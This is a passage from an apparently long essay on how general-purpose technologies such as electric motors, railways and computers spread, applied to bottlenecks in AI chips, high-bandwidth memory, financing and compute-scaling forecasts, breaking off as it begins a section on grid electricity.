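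Cycles can persist even when adoption is staggered. In Helpman and Trajtenberg's follow-up, *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, sectors of the economy adopt a new technology one after another. Each adoption brings a slow phase and a fast phase, and a period of sustained growth comes at the end. These cycles could show up in national figures if the sectors are few and large. They would tend to blur together across hundreds of small sectors, provided that developing components for one sector did not draw many workers away from the others.

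Other technologies may be spreading at the same time. *A General Theory of Sustained Growth with CoExisting GPTs* extends an earlier growth model to any number of general-purpose technologies in use at once, each of which takes time to reach its full potential. In this model, a slowdown in one can coincide with rapid gains from another. Bekar and colleagues conclude that such technologies can renew growth without causing a slowdown or a surge. But technologies that depend heavily on one another may boom and slump together, as the hubs in Roman and Bertolotti's network suggest.

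Averaging also works only for things that add up. A delay at one of a hundred data centres answering users' questions barely affects their combined output, but the slowest station on an assembly line sets the pace for the whole line. Averaging doesn't help a single indivisible project either. A training run that needs more power than any existing site can supply has to wait for a larger site, even if the national total is growing smoothly, unless engineers can split the run between several sites.

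## What electricity and railways show

American factories took about forty years to replace steam with electricity. Their productivity grew slowly for most of that time and then surged in the 1920s. Helpman and Trajtenberg's model can reproduce this pattern, but we can learn what delayed the surge only from the history.

The economic historian Paul David (1990) made the case famous by comparing the computer with the dynamo, a machine that generates electricity. In 1899, 17 years after Thomas Edison first sold electric power, only 3 per cent of American homes had electric light. Electric motors made up less than 5 per cent of the capacity driving factory machinery and took roughly two more decades to reach half. The figures below come from Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, with both productivity measures set to 100 in 1899.

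| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

The electric share rose by 20 to 28 percentage points in every decade, but output per hour rose by 28 per cent in the first twenty years and by 72 per cent in the next ten. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) puts total factor productivity growth in manufacturing at less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, and at more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. The number of motors therefore can't explain the timing of the surge, and how factories used them mattered more.

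### From one shaft to many motors

A steam-powered factory usually had one engine, which turned a long steel shaft under the ceiling of each floor. Belts carried the motion from these line shafts to the machines, which therefore had to stand in rows alongside the shafts. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reports that turning the shafts alone took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power.

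The first electric factories kept nearly all of this equipment. Their owners replaced the steam engine with a large motor that turned the same shafts. During the 1890s some manufacturers began to divide their machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor. The last step was unit drive, which put a motor on every machine and eliminated the shafts. A few firms tried it before 1900, but it became the usual method only after the First World War.

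Without shafts, managers could arrange machines in the order the work passed through them. Roofs could be lighter because they no longer had to support heavy shafting, and overhead cranes could move materials anywhere in the building. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that electric drive often raised output by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machines and workers.

### What the factories were waiting for

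Large factories could electrify without a grid by generating their own power. In 1909, Devine reports, 64 per cent of the motor capacity in factories ran on power made on site. By 1919, 57 per cent ran on power bought from utilities, whose new steam turbines cost less per unit of power the larger they were. The grid mattered more to small firms, many of which could not afford a power plant and had been renting shaft power along with their floor space. Supplying them cheaply required a large station with many customers, which is something like a minimum-scale threshold. Each local power system had to reach that threshold separately, and they probably did so at different times.

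Falling electricity prices also helped. David and Wright find that electrification gained real momentum only after 1914 to 1917, when utility rates fell substantially. But fuel or purchased electricity made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of a product, so even free power would have saved a manufacturer about 3 per cent at most. Wengenroth (1993), in *How They Won the Market Electric Motors in Competition with Steam Engines*, similarly argues that where steam was already established, electricity could hardly compete on energy costs and had to do something steam could not easily do. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power.

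The main obstacle seems to have been the existing factories. David and Wright attribute the slow pace before the 1920s largely to the fact that replacing a working plant was unprofitable. Machine tool makers also had to redesign their products. In 1904, several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30 per cent of their range for unit drive. One shoe factory in Maine kept using line shafts until 1962.

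Slow rebuilding explains the delay better than it explains the burst. Rebuilding at different times gives a steady climb, as with data centres that open on different dates, so a burst requires many owners to rebuild at about the same time. Owners had good reasons to rebuild in the 1920s. Investment conditions were favourable, and hourly industrial wages, relative to other prices, were 50 to 70 per cent higher than a decade earlier, mainly because war and then legislation had ended mass immigration from Europe. Higher wages made an efficient layout more valuable. They also led firms to hire more carefully and keep workers longer, which David and Wright consider a second cause of the burst, largely independent of electricity.

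Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries, so the cause must have been something they shared. That could be electricity, but it could also be wages or the investment boom. Output per unit of capital rose more in the industries that had electrified more, and this correlation grew stronger during the decade, which is better evidence for electricity. Electrification and new factory layouts look like complements, but there is much less evidence that the surge began when either reached a critical level.

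The burst also looks smaller in wider averages. Over the decade, total factor productivity rose by 76 per cent in manufacturing but by only 22 per cent in the whole private domestic economy. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports a measure of American productivity that adjusts for changes in the quality of labour and capital. It grew by about 1.4 per cent a year from 1890 to 1966, and only slightly faster after 1929 than before. Including the 1920s in the earlier period hides some of the contrast, but a forecast that extended the long-run trend would not have been far wrong.

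### How a shortage attracts inventors

Electricity supply faced a hard technical limit in its early years, and inventors overcame it much faster than manufacturers rebuilt their factories. The historian Thomas Hughes used the military term "reverse salient" for limits of this kind, where one part of a growing technological system falls behind and holds back the rest. One of his main examples is the short reach of the direct current that Edison's stations supplied.

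The power lost in a cable equals the square of the current multiplied by the cable's resistance. Suppose a station sends out 11 kilowatts at 110 volts, roughly the voltage of Edison's lamps. The current is 100 amperes, so a cable with a resistance of 0.1 ohms wastes 1 kilowatt. A cable ten times as long has a resistance of 1 ohm and would waste 10 of the 11 kilowatts. At 1,100 volts, the same power needs only 10 amperes, and the long cable wastes 0.1 kilowatts. Thicker cables also reduce the loss, but copper was expensive, so Edison's stations could serve only customers within about a mile.

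The solution was to send power at a high voltage and lower it near the customer. Transformers can change the voltage of alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. Cross explains in *The resurgence of direct current* that transformers do not work well with direct current, which was a key reason why alternating current won. George Westinghouse introduced alternating current for lighting in 1886, only four years after Edison began selling power. The alternating-current station at Niagara Falls began generating in 1895.

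The next obstacle was the lack of a good motor for alternating current. Nikola Tesla developed one in 1888, and Westinghouse put it on the market in 1892. Its speed was hard to vary, which made it unsuitable for many machine tools. That mattered less after about 1900, as manufacturers began to use more specialised machines that needed only a narrow range of speeds.

This history counts against long plateaus. When a shortage holds back a whole industry, inventors can see where the rewards are, just as Besiroglu expects investors to. But historians are more likely to write about reverse salients that somebody corrected, so the examples probably make the process look more reliable than it is. And a rival system, which Edison opposed, overcame the limit on distance that his own had not.

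One company could develop a transformer and sell it everywhere, but the outdated factories belonged to thousands of owners, who each had to decide when to rebuild. A bottleneck may therefore last much longer when removing it means replacing a lot of working equipment than when it requires a single invention.

### How much did the railways matter?

Railways seem more likely than electric motors to show a threshold effect, because a railway is useless until it is complete. They are also the standard example in the big push model, and many historians once considered them indispensable to American growth.

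The economist Robert Fogel challenged that view in 1964. He calculated what he called the social saving, the extra cost of moving the same goods in 1890 by the next best means, mainly wagons, rivers and canals. For agricultural goods it came to about 2.7 per cent of national output. Fogel thought the true loss would have been smaller, because without railways people would have dug more canals and improved their roads.

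Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, estimate that removing all the railways in 1890 would have cut the total value of American farmland by 60 per cent, and that new canals or better roads could have offset little of the loss. Farmland produced only a small part of national income, so when converted into yearly income the loss is about 3.2 per cent of national output, only moderately more than Fogel found.

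The methods differ more than the results do. Fogel kept the pattern of shipments fixed and asked what it would have cost without trains. Donaldson and Hornbeck let the pattern change. A simple comparison of counties with and without a railway would mislead, because a new line also affects distant counties by giving them new customers and competitors. They therefore calculated each county's market access, which is the sum over all other counties of

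population / (cost of trading with that county)^θ

where θ measures how quickly trade falls as its cost rises. They then compared changes in market access with changes in land values as the network grew between 1870 and 1890. A 1 per cent increase in market access raised the value of a county's farmland by about half a per cent. Land is a good place to look for the effect because it cannot move, so its price reflects how much a location has gained.

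Both estimates concern agriculture. Railways also helped factories to expand, and expanding a factory can add more to the value of output than it costs. If a firm spends 100 to make goods that it sells for 120, spending another 10 on inputs produces goods worth 12. Fogel's method leaves out such gains because it counts only the cost of transport. Including them for manufacturing makes the total benefit of the railways much larger than 3 per cent.

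Both estimates cover farming alone, and each amounts to less than a year's growth, since American output grew by about 3.8 per cent a year in the 1890s on Devine's figures. Canals and wagons were evidently fair substitutes for trains in much of the country, although not on the dry plains far from any navigable river. A county's first line could transform it, but counties got their first lines at different times over several decades, and neither estimate depends on the network reaching a critical size. This is only weak evidence against a national threshold, because Donaldson and Hornbeck's main estimate applies the same percentage effect to large and small networks and so does not test for a jump.

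### Computers and the productivity J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. According to David, output per hour in American business grew by about 3.1 per cent a year between 1950 and 1972. Growth then fell to 1.3 per cent a year between 1972 and 1988, and to 0.8 per cent between 1988 and 1996, even as companies bought more and more computers. After 1995 the growth rate rose by about a percentage point.

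Part of the explanation is that computers were still a small share of the economy. David cites estimates by Daniel Sichel, in which computer hardware earned about 0.9 per cent of national income between 1987 and 1993 and grew by about 17 per cent a year. Multiplying the two gives a contribution to growth of only 0.15 percentage points a year, and software added about 0.1. The small size of the input is enough to explain this small effect, without a bottleneck.

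Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, compares computing with steam in Britain and electricity in America. He finds that computing's contribution was already relatively large before 1995, so the real puzzle is why economists expected so much so soon. The newsletter *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* instead argues that the economy of 1987 still lacked inventions that built on the computer, such as the internet and online commerce. The two views are compatible, since computers could have been contributing a respectable amount before their most valuable uses existed.

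Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson offer another explanation, the productivity J-curve. To use a new general-purpose technology, firms have to retrain staff and reorganise their work. Much of this is investment, but national statistics include the workers' time in inputs and omit what they create from output.

Suppose 100 workers make 100 units of goods a year. For two years, ten of them redesign the firm's processes instead, and their work is worth 10 units a year. The statistics record only the 90 units of goods, so measured productivity falls by 10 per cent. Everyone then returns to making goods. If the new processes earn a return of 15 per cent on the 20 units invested, output rises to 103, and measured productivity ends 3 per cent higher than it began. The firm's true productivity has not changed, because the missing 10 units a year were an investment and the extra 3 are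 the return on it.

Measured productivity therefore falls below actual productivity and later grows faster than it, producing a roughly J-shaped curve. In Helpman and Trajtenberg's model, real progress pauses while developers work on components, but the J-curve can appear in the statistics even if progress never pauses.

After correcting for unmeasured investment in computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that American total factor productivity was 15.9 per cent above the official level at the end of 2017. The correction relies on stock prices. If investors value a company at much more than its recorded assets, the method attributes part of the difference to unrecorded assets. But a high share price can also reflect market power or over-optimism, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain.

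The mechanism is more convincing than the number. It also weakens productivity statistics as evidence for the bottleneck account, because a slump followed by a surge may be partly an accounting error. This applies to the 1920s as well, since manufacturers who rearranged their factories were making this kind of investment.

### How often does technology jump?

Electricity, railways and computers are famous cases, so they may not be typical. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has looked for abrupt jumps in a wider range of technologies. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) covers 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the energy of particle accelerators.

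The survey measures a jump by how many years early an advance came. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. If someone reaches 800 five years later, that is 100 years' worth of progress in five years, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts counted jumps of at least ten years and called those of at least 100 years large. It called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record fell well outside it.

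The researchers found 88 jumps of ten years or more, from 63 events. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust. Such jumps appeared in 32 per cent of the trends and accounted for an average of 14 per cent of all progress. Because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, they treat these figures as a loose upper bound for technology in general.

Technologies that seem likely to have jumped often show no jump when examined. The forum post *A prior for technological discontinuities* lists candidates, and according to a comment beneath it, AI Impacts had examined eight of them in its survey and found jumps in three.

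Several of the ten large, robust events in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) have nothing to do with infrastructure, including the first nuclear weapons, a superconductor that worked at much higher temperatures than earlier ones, and a German gun that fired shells 25 miles into the air. The steamship Great Eastern was bigger than its market needed and ran at a loss for years.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, is an example of a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but this made no difference to the record for the fastest ocean crossing until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The first to succeed averaged around four times the speed of the fastest liner. Range was the bottleneck, and the unused speed was an overhang. The first intercontinental missile produced a jump in much the same way. Grace points out that someone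 watching the trends in rocket speed could have predicted it.

Only two of the ten jumps clearly came from completing a piece of infrastructure, and both were telegraph cables across the Atlantic. Before the first cable opened in 1858, a message took more than a week to cross by ship. The cable carried a 98-word message in 16 hours. It failed after about a month, and the next working cable opened in 1866. For short messages, the two cables were jumps of 2,085 and 1,335 years. The George Washington Bridge is also on the list, but its jump was in span length, which Grace links partly to a new theory of bridge design.

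According to Grace, the wait between them was mostly for money and support, and one determined businessman, Cyrus Field, may have shortened it by years. The size of the jump also depends on what one measures. The first cable was so slow that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

Trends in single features of products, such as the size of ships, had 4.6 jumps each on average, while other trends had 0.7. One would expect this difference if steps in one part of a technology tend to average out in its overall performance.

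Another pattern fits the bottleneck account less well. In the worked example with chips and power, growth returned to its old rate after the burst. But 15 of the trends that AI Impacts studied had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace concludes that a jump makes further fast progress more likely, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, many jumps come from a better method, and fewer from catching up after a delay.

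Transatlantic cables later became so numerous that opening another one hardly changed their combined capacity. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years' worth of progress in that capacity between 1956 and 2018.

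## Chips, memory and money

Advanced AI chips come from very few suppliers. TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all of the processors, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory that goes with them. The supply of chips has so far grown quickly and fairly smoothly, although it could grow in large steps because delays have little chance to average out across so few suppliers. Memory prices have soared over the same period.

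### From wafer to cluster

TSMC prints processors onto silicon wafers and cuts the wafers into dies, the small rectangles that do the arithmetic. Ordinary memory would leave such fast processors waiting for data much of the time, so they use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which memory makers build by stacking memory chips. TSMC mounts the dies and the HBM side by side on a thin silicon wiring layer, a packaging method it calls CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). The packaged chips then go into servers, which a data-centre operator connects into a cluster.

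| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Making the processor dies | about 16 weeks before the chip ships |
| Obtaining the HBM | at least 8 weeks before the chip ships |
| Packaging | about 8 weeks before the chip ships |
| Installing chips in a finished data centre | a few weeks to 3 months |
| Building a data centre | 1 to 2 years, up to 3 for a very large one |
| Re-equipping an existing chip plant | about 2 years |
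| Building a new memory plant | at least 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge processor plant | 4 to 5 years |

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated the manufacturing times. Most of the construction times come from its *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), and the figure for memory plants comes from CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*.

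A wafer that TSMC starts in January can be part of a working cluster by July, but expanding the plants takes years. TSMC can expand faster than the table estimates. Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company announced another plant in Tainan for its advanced 3-nanometre process, due to start production in the first half of 2028.

Packaging was the tightest stage in late 2024. TSMC's packaging capacity grew from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000 to 40,000 a year later and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, and the shortage eased. By then HBM had become the bottleneck. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), all three HBM makers had effectively sold out, and the shortage was likely to last through 2027.

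Processor dies limited AI companies less than packaging and memory did. In 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only about 12 per cent of its most advanced dies. Most of the rest went into phones and computers, so AI companies could get more dies by outbidding the makers of those devices. They couldn't get much more HBM this way because there were hardly any other buyers.

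Memory is still the best single candidate for the main constraint on chip production in late 2026. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites a forecast that the gap between supply and demand in packaging would narrow from about 20 per cent early in the year to 10 per cent by its end, leaving HBM as the main constraint. But in September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported shortages of both packaging and TSMC's most advanced wafers. So if HBM suddenly became plentiful, chip production would probably rise only a little before another stage limited it.

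### A forecast to check

Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined four constraints that might stop the fourfold annual growth in the computing used for the largest training runs. They were power, chips, data, and the time data takes to move through a model and between chips.

For each limit, the researchers projected supply in 2030 from past growth and suppliers' plans. They assumed that one developer could obtain 10 to 40 per cent of the chips or distributed power available for AI, and that a training run would last two to nine months. They calculated how many arithmetic operations (FLOP) such a run could perform. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2×10^25 FLOP. In the table, an H100 equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip at the time, and a token is a word or part of a word.

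| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3×10^29 |
| Power across linked sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10^29 to 5×10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 |
| Delays | | 3×10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch estimated the power needed by scaling up from an existing training run. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 4×10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s, which needed about 27 megawatts including cooling. A run of 2×10^29 FLOP would be 5,000 times as large. But Epoch expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, less precise arithmetic to halve the energy needed again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as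 Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

Delays limit training because it is a long series of steps. In each step, the chips pass a batch of data through the model's layers in order, pass corrections back, and adjust the model. More chips can process a larger batch, but they cannot make a step shorter than the time these passes take. Beyond a certain size, larger batches also add little benefit.

Epoch concluded that training runs of about 2×10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with power as the first constraint and chips as the second. A run of that size would use 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, which is about where fourfold annual growth would lead, so by Epoch's estimate the trend could continue until then. Epoch did not predict that anyone would pay for such a run.

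The chip forecast now looks cautious. Epoch estimated that one run of this size would need almost 20 million H100 equivalents, which implies about 100 million worldwide if one laboratory had a fifth of the supply. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. If that total grows 2.5-fold a year, it will pass 100 million in the second half of 2027. Packaging capacity has also grown faster than the 60 per cent a year that TSMC planned in 2024. At that rate, capacity would rise from about 34,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 87,000 at the end of 2026, but TechSoda cites a forecast of 120,000 to 140,000.

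The size of actual training runs is harder to check, because there is little public data on the leading companies' models after early 2025. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that the largest runs of 2024 used roughly 3×10^26 FLOP, 15 times as much as GPT-4. To reach 2×10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030, the largest runs would have to grow about threefold a year, so the forecast is still achievable. But even if the world has enough chips, a run that large is not guaranteed, since companies also need chips for experiments and for serving customers.

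### New sales and the installed total

Figures on the growth of AI computing are easy to confuse because some cover only the chips sold in a period and others cover all the chips in existence. The computing power of new chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year, doubling about every nine months, according to an October 2026 analysis by Epoch AI.

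The total grew faster than that. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that it tripled in 2025. Its *Data Insights* gives a November 2026 figure of 2.6-fold growth over the latest year, based on a slightly different measure of computing power.

Steady growth in sales can produce this apparent slowdown. Suppose annual sales grow 2.5-fold each year, from 1 million chips to 2.5, 6.25 and 15.6 million. The total sold is then 1, 3.5, 9.75 and 25.4 million, which is growth of 3.5-fold, then 2.8-fold, then 2.6-fold. At first, each year's sales are large compared with everything sold before. Later, the total's growth rate falls towards that of annual sales, even if nothing has gone wrong in the supply chain.

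Epoch found some signs since 2024 that sales may also be slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Sales of single product lines are much less steady than the whole market. For example, the total computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

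Some of the chips sold are not yet running. If installation takes three months, about 16 million H100 equivalents were operating at the end of 2025, out of 20 million sold. If it takes six months, about 12 million were operating.

### Why memory became so expensive

HBM is a type of DRAM, the working memory in almost every computer and phone. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports estimates that worldwide DRAM revenue rose 369 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, to nearly $200 billion, while shipments rose only about 4 per cent. Revenue per unit shipped was therefore about 4.5 times as high as a year earlier. Some of the increase may come from a shift towards HBM, which costs more than ordinary memory, but most of it must come from higher prices for the same products.

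Memory prices rose most steeply last winter. The research firm TrendForce, cited in Evertiq's *DRAMpocalypse* (2026), expected contract prices for conventional DRAM to rise by 90 to 95 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, after a rise of 45 to 50 per cent in the previous quarter. Together those increases would nearly triple the price in six months. Prices were still rising in July, and delivery times were getting longer, according to Han's *Memory shortages deepen as prices climb into the second half of 2026* (2026).

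AI affects the memory market more than one would expect from the number of chips it uses. Sharma (2026), in *How AI boom is exhausting memory supply, sending RAM prices soaring*, explains that making one bit of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes the capacity that could make about three bits of conventional memory. Memory makers have moved production to HBM anyway, because AI companies are less sensitive to price than laptop makers.

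The shortage followed a glut in early 2023, when the industry held 31 weeks of unsold memory, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*. Makers cut output because producing more would have pushed prices even further below their costs. Stocks were back to normal by 2024, just as demand for AI chips was surging. IDC (2026) attributes the present shortage mainly to that demand, but also to the main producers deliberately holding back output to put profit ahead of volume. Holding back is easier with only three large makers, because each can be fairly sure that the others won't flood the market.

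### From shortage to glut

Memory makers must commit to a new plant based on a forecast of demand at least two years ahead. Suppose they begin with exactly enough capacity, 100 units, when demand starts to grow by 30 per cent a year. They expect this growth to continue, so they order enough capacity to meet the demand they expect two years later. But after year 2, growth slows to 10 per cent, then 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent.

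| Year | Demand at the normal price | Capacity | Shortage or surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 130 | 100 | −30 |
| 2 | 169 | 100 | −69 |
| 3 | 186 | 220 | +34 |
| 4 | 195 | 286 | +91 |
| 5 | 200 | 286 | +86 |

Demand never falls in this example, yet a severe shortage becomes a glut within a year. If demand had kept growing by 30 per cent, it would have been 220 in year 3 and 286 in year 4, and the same plants would have met that demand exactly. If plants took one year to build, the shortage would end a year earlier and the surplus would never exceed 34.

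Real makers know this history, so they order less and the shortage lasts longer. Hoarding makes their decision harder because a buyer who is stockpiling looks much like one whose needs have grown. CIGI describes reports of hoarding from Shenzhen to California.

Customers can take on some of the risk. Major buyers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and the machines to equip them. These offers work like the long contracts between factories and a railway.

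The memory shortage probably won't ease before late 2027. In *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, CSIS does not expect SK Hynix's planned plants to help much before then. Hwang (2026), in *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 27*, expects the turning point in 2028, when several new plants increase production. Another glut could follow, although TechInsights thinks the memory market is becoming less cyclical because most HBM is not a commodity. The lack of interchangeable products may protect makers from a price war, but it would not help much if AI companies cut their orders, since few other customers need HBM.

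### Money as an input

Investors have to pay for all this long before it earns anything. Epoch estimates that worldwide capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 per cent of world output. This spending already takes up most of the operating profits of the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. TSMC alone plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

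Profits no longer cover all their spending, so companies are borrowing. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that AI-related bond issues by the hyperscalers would more than double in 2026, to over $305 billion. That is about 8 per cent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The hyperscalers' financial exposure, including other commitments, exceeds $4 trillion, according to Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks*.

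On 26 November 2026 the Bank of England warned that AI financing was becoming "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Nvidia, for example, has backed other companies in the AI supply chain. If a chipmaker guarantees a customer's debts and demand then falls, it loses sales and may also have to pay those debts. The Bank thought such arrangements could come under strain if expectations of AI revenue fell, and that stress at one firm can make borrowing harder for similar projects. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, in The Business Times, reports that major share indices had fallen by around 4 to 6 per cent in three months, with little effect on other markets so far.

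### Why growth may slow near the end of the decade

The leading laboratories can still grow faster than the chip industry by taking a larger share of its output. Epoch estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's operating AI computing at the end of 2025. If their computing quadruples each year while the world total triples, a 20 per cent share becomes about 80 per cent within five years. After that, their computing can grow only slightly faster than the world total.

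Quadrupling every year would then require capital spending to more than double annually, even with better chips. If spending were $1 trillion in 2027 and doubled each year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8 per cent of today's world output. Epoch thinks this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

AI revenue is growing fast enough that it might eventually pay for the infrastructure being built. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May. That is still small compared with the industry's spending, and it is unlikely to keep tripling every quarter. But investors can justify funding construction now if they believe future revenue will cover the cost.

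AI chips have become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, so if spending stayed flat, the computing power sold each year would still grow by about 30 per cent, compared with today's 2.5-fold annual growth. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. At that pace, repeating the scaling of the six years after ChatGPT's release would take 20 to 25 years, unless AI becomes capable enough to change the economics.

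Lead times could also slow growth. In its 2025 article, Epoch estimated that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's computing power adds about a year between planning a project and seeing its results. Investors who want evidence of returns before spending more must therefore wait longer before each increase. On this reasoning, a laboratory that would otherwise have a trillion dollars' worth of computing power around 2030 would not have it until around 2035.

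There is little sign of that delay yet. The projection started from OpenAI's spending on computing, which was growing 2.2-fold a year, but the company expected to triple that spending in 2026. xAI also finished its first Colossus cluster in 122 days, when such projects typically took one to two years. However, the prediction is mostly about much larger sums, so 2026 is an early test of it.

### What a slowdown would delay

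In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate how slower growth in computing power would affect what AI can do. They use METR's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do software tasks that an AI completes successfully 50% of the time. The time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, while computing power for research and training also grew at a steady rate.

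In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and algorithms improve only through experiments, which also need compute. If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon therefore eventually grows half as fast too. As a partial check, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms. Doubling training compute lengthened the time horizon by about 37 per cent. This relationship was roughly constant over four orders of magnitude, though it seemed to weaken somewhat for the largest models.

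OpenAI's spending projections show growth in computing slowing from about 2028. A forecast based on those projections has AI completing one-month tasks half the time in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the simple trend implies. The forecast delay for 80 per cent reliability on those tasks is seven years.

More distant milestones are delayed more because more of the growth takes place after the slowdown. Suppose each doubling takes 7 months before the slowdown and 14 months afterwards. A milestone two doublings beyond the slowdown comes 14 months late, while one ten doublings beyond it comes 70 months late. Requiring higher reliability has the same effect, since the 80 per cent horizon starts out shorter and needs more doublings to reach a given length. If returns to computing also decline, the delays grow, and the one-week horizon at 50 per cent reliability would come seven years late instead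 of two.

The forecast's weakest assumption is that only computing improves algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a self-sustaining acceleration in software. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving growth in computing then reduces growth in the time horizon by 45 per cent instead of 50. AI systems that do research could matter much more. METR later found that Anthropic's progress had doubled without faster growth in training compute. This is some evidence against the assumption, though faster growth in experimental compute could explain part of the doubling. The forecast delays are better read as what would happen if AI contributed little to its own research.

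### A threshold or a rising price?

Sales of AI computing kept growing at around 2.5-fold a year while the bottleneck moved from packaging to memory. They might have grown faster without the shortages, but they did not visibly stall during the packaging shortage or jump when TSMC caught up, as they should have if chip supply had a threshold.

The memory shortage has acted more like a rising price than a hard limit. AI companies paid more, and memory makers moved capacity to them from other customers. Micron scaled back part of its consumer business, and memory rose to about 20 per cent of a laptop's hardware cost. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52 per cent at the start of 2024 to 63 per cent at the end of 2025. Scarcity would be expected to raise memory's share, since AI chips need it, but newer chips also carry more memory, which could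 explain some of the increase.

AI companies can get more chips by outbidding other buyers only while those buyers have capacity to lose. AI companies used about 12 per cent of the most advanced processor dies in 2025, so they can still take many more. They already buy nearly all the HBM, so more of it must come from converting ordinary memory production lines or building new ones. As fewer lines remain to convert, higher prices will buy less extra memory, and growth will depend more on when new plants open. TSMC's nearly 25 current construction projects should open at different times, but several memory plants may start up close together around 2028.

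Money is the input most likely to cause a pause, because almost every project needs it and lenders can become cautious about all of them at once. Installed chips would keep working, so total computing power would grow more slowly instead of shrinking. If the new memory plants opened during the slump, any company that could still borrow would find memory cheap and plentiful.

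## Electricity and the grid

An operator can install AI chips in a finished data centre within weeks, but connecting the building to the grid can take years. This delay left Amazon with unused server racks in warehouses.

### What has to exist first

A power station generates electricity, and high-voltage transmission lines carry it across the country. At a substation near the data centre, large transformers lower the voltage. Switchgear (heavy-duty switches and circuit breakers) sends the power around the site and cuts it off when something fails. The owner also needs building permits, an agreement with the grid operator and, if the site burns gas to make its own power, an air-pollution permit.

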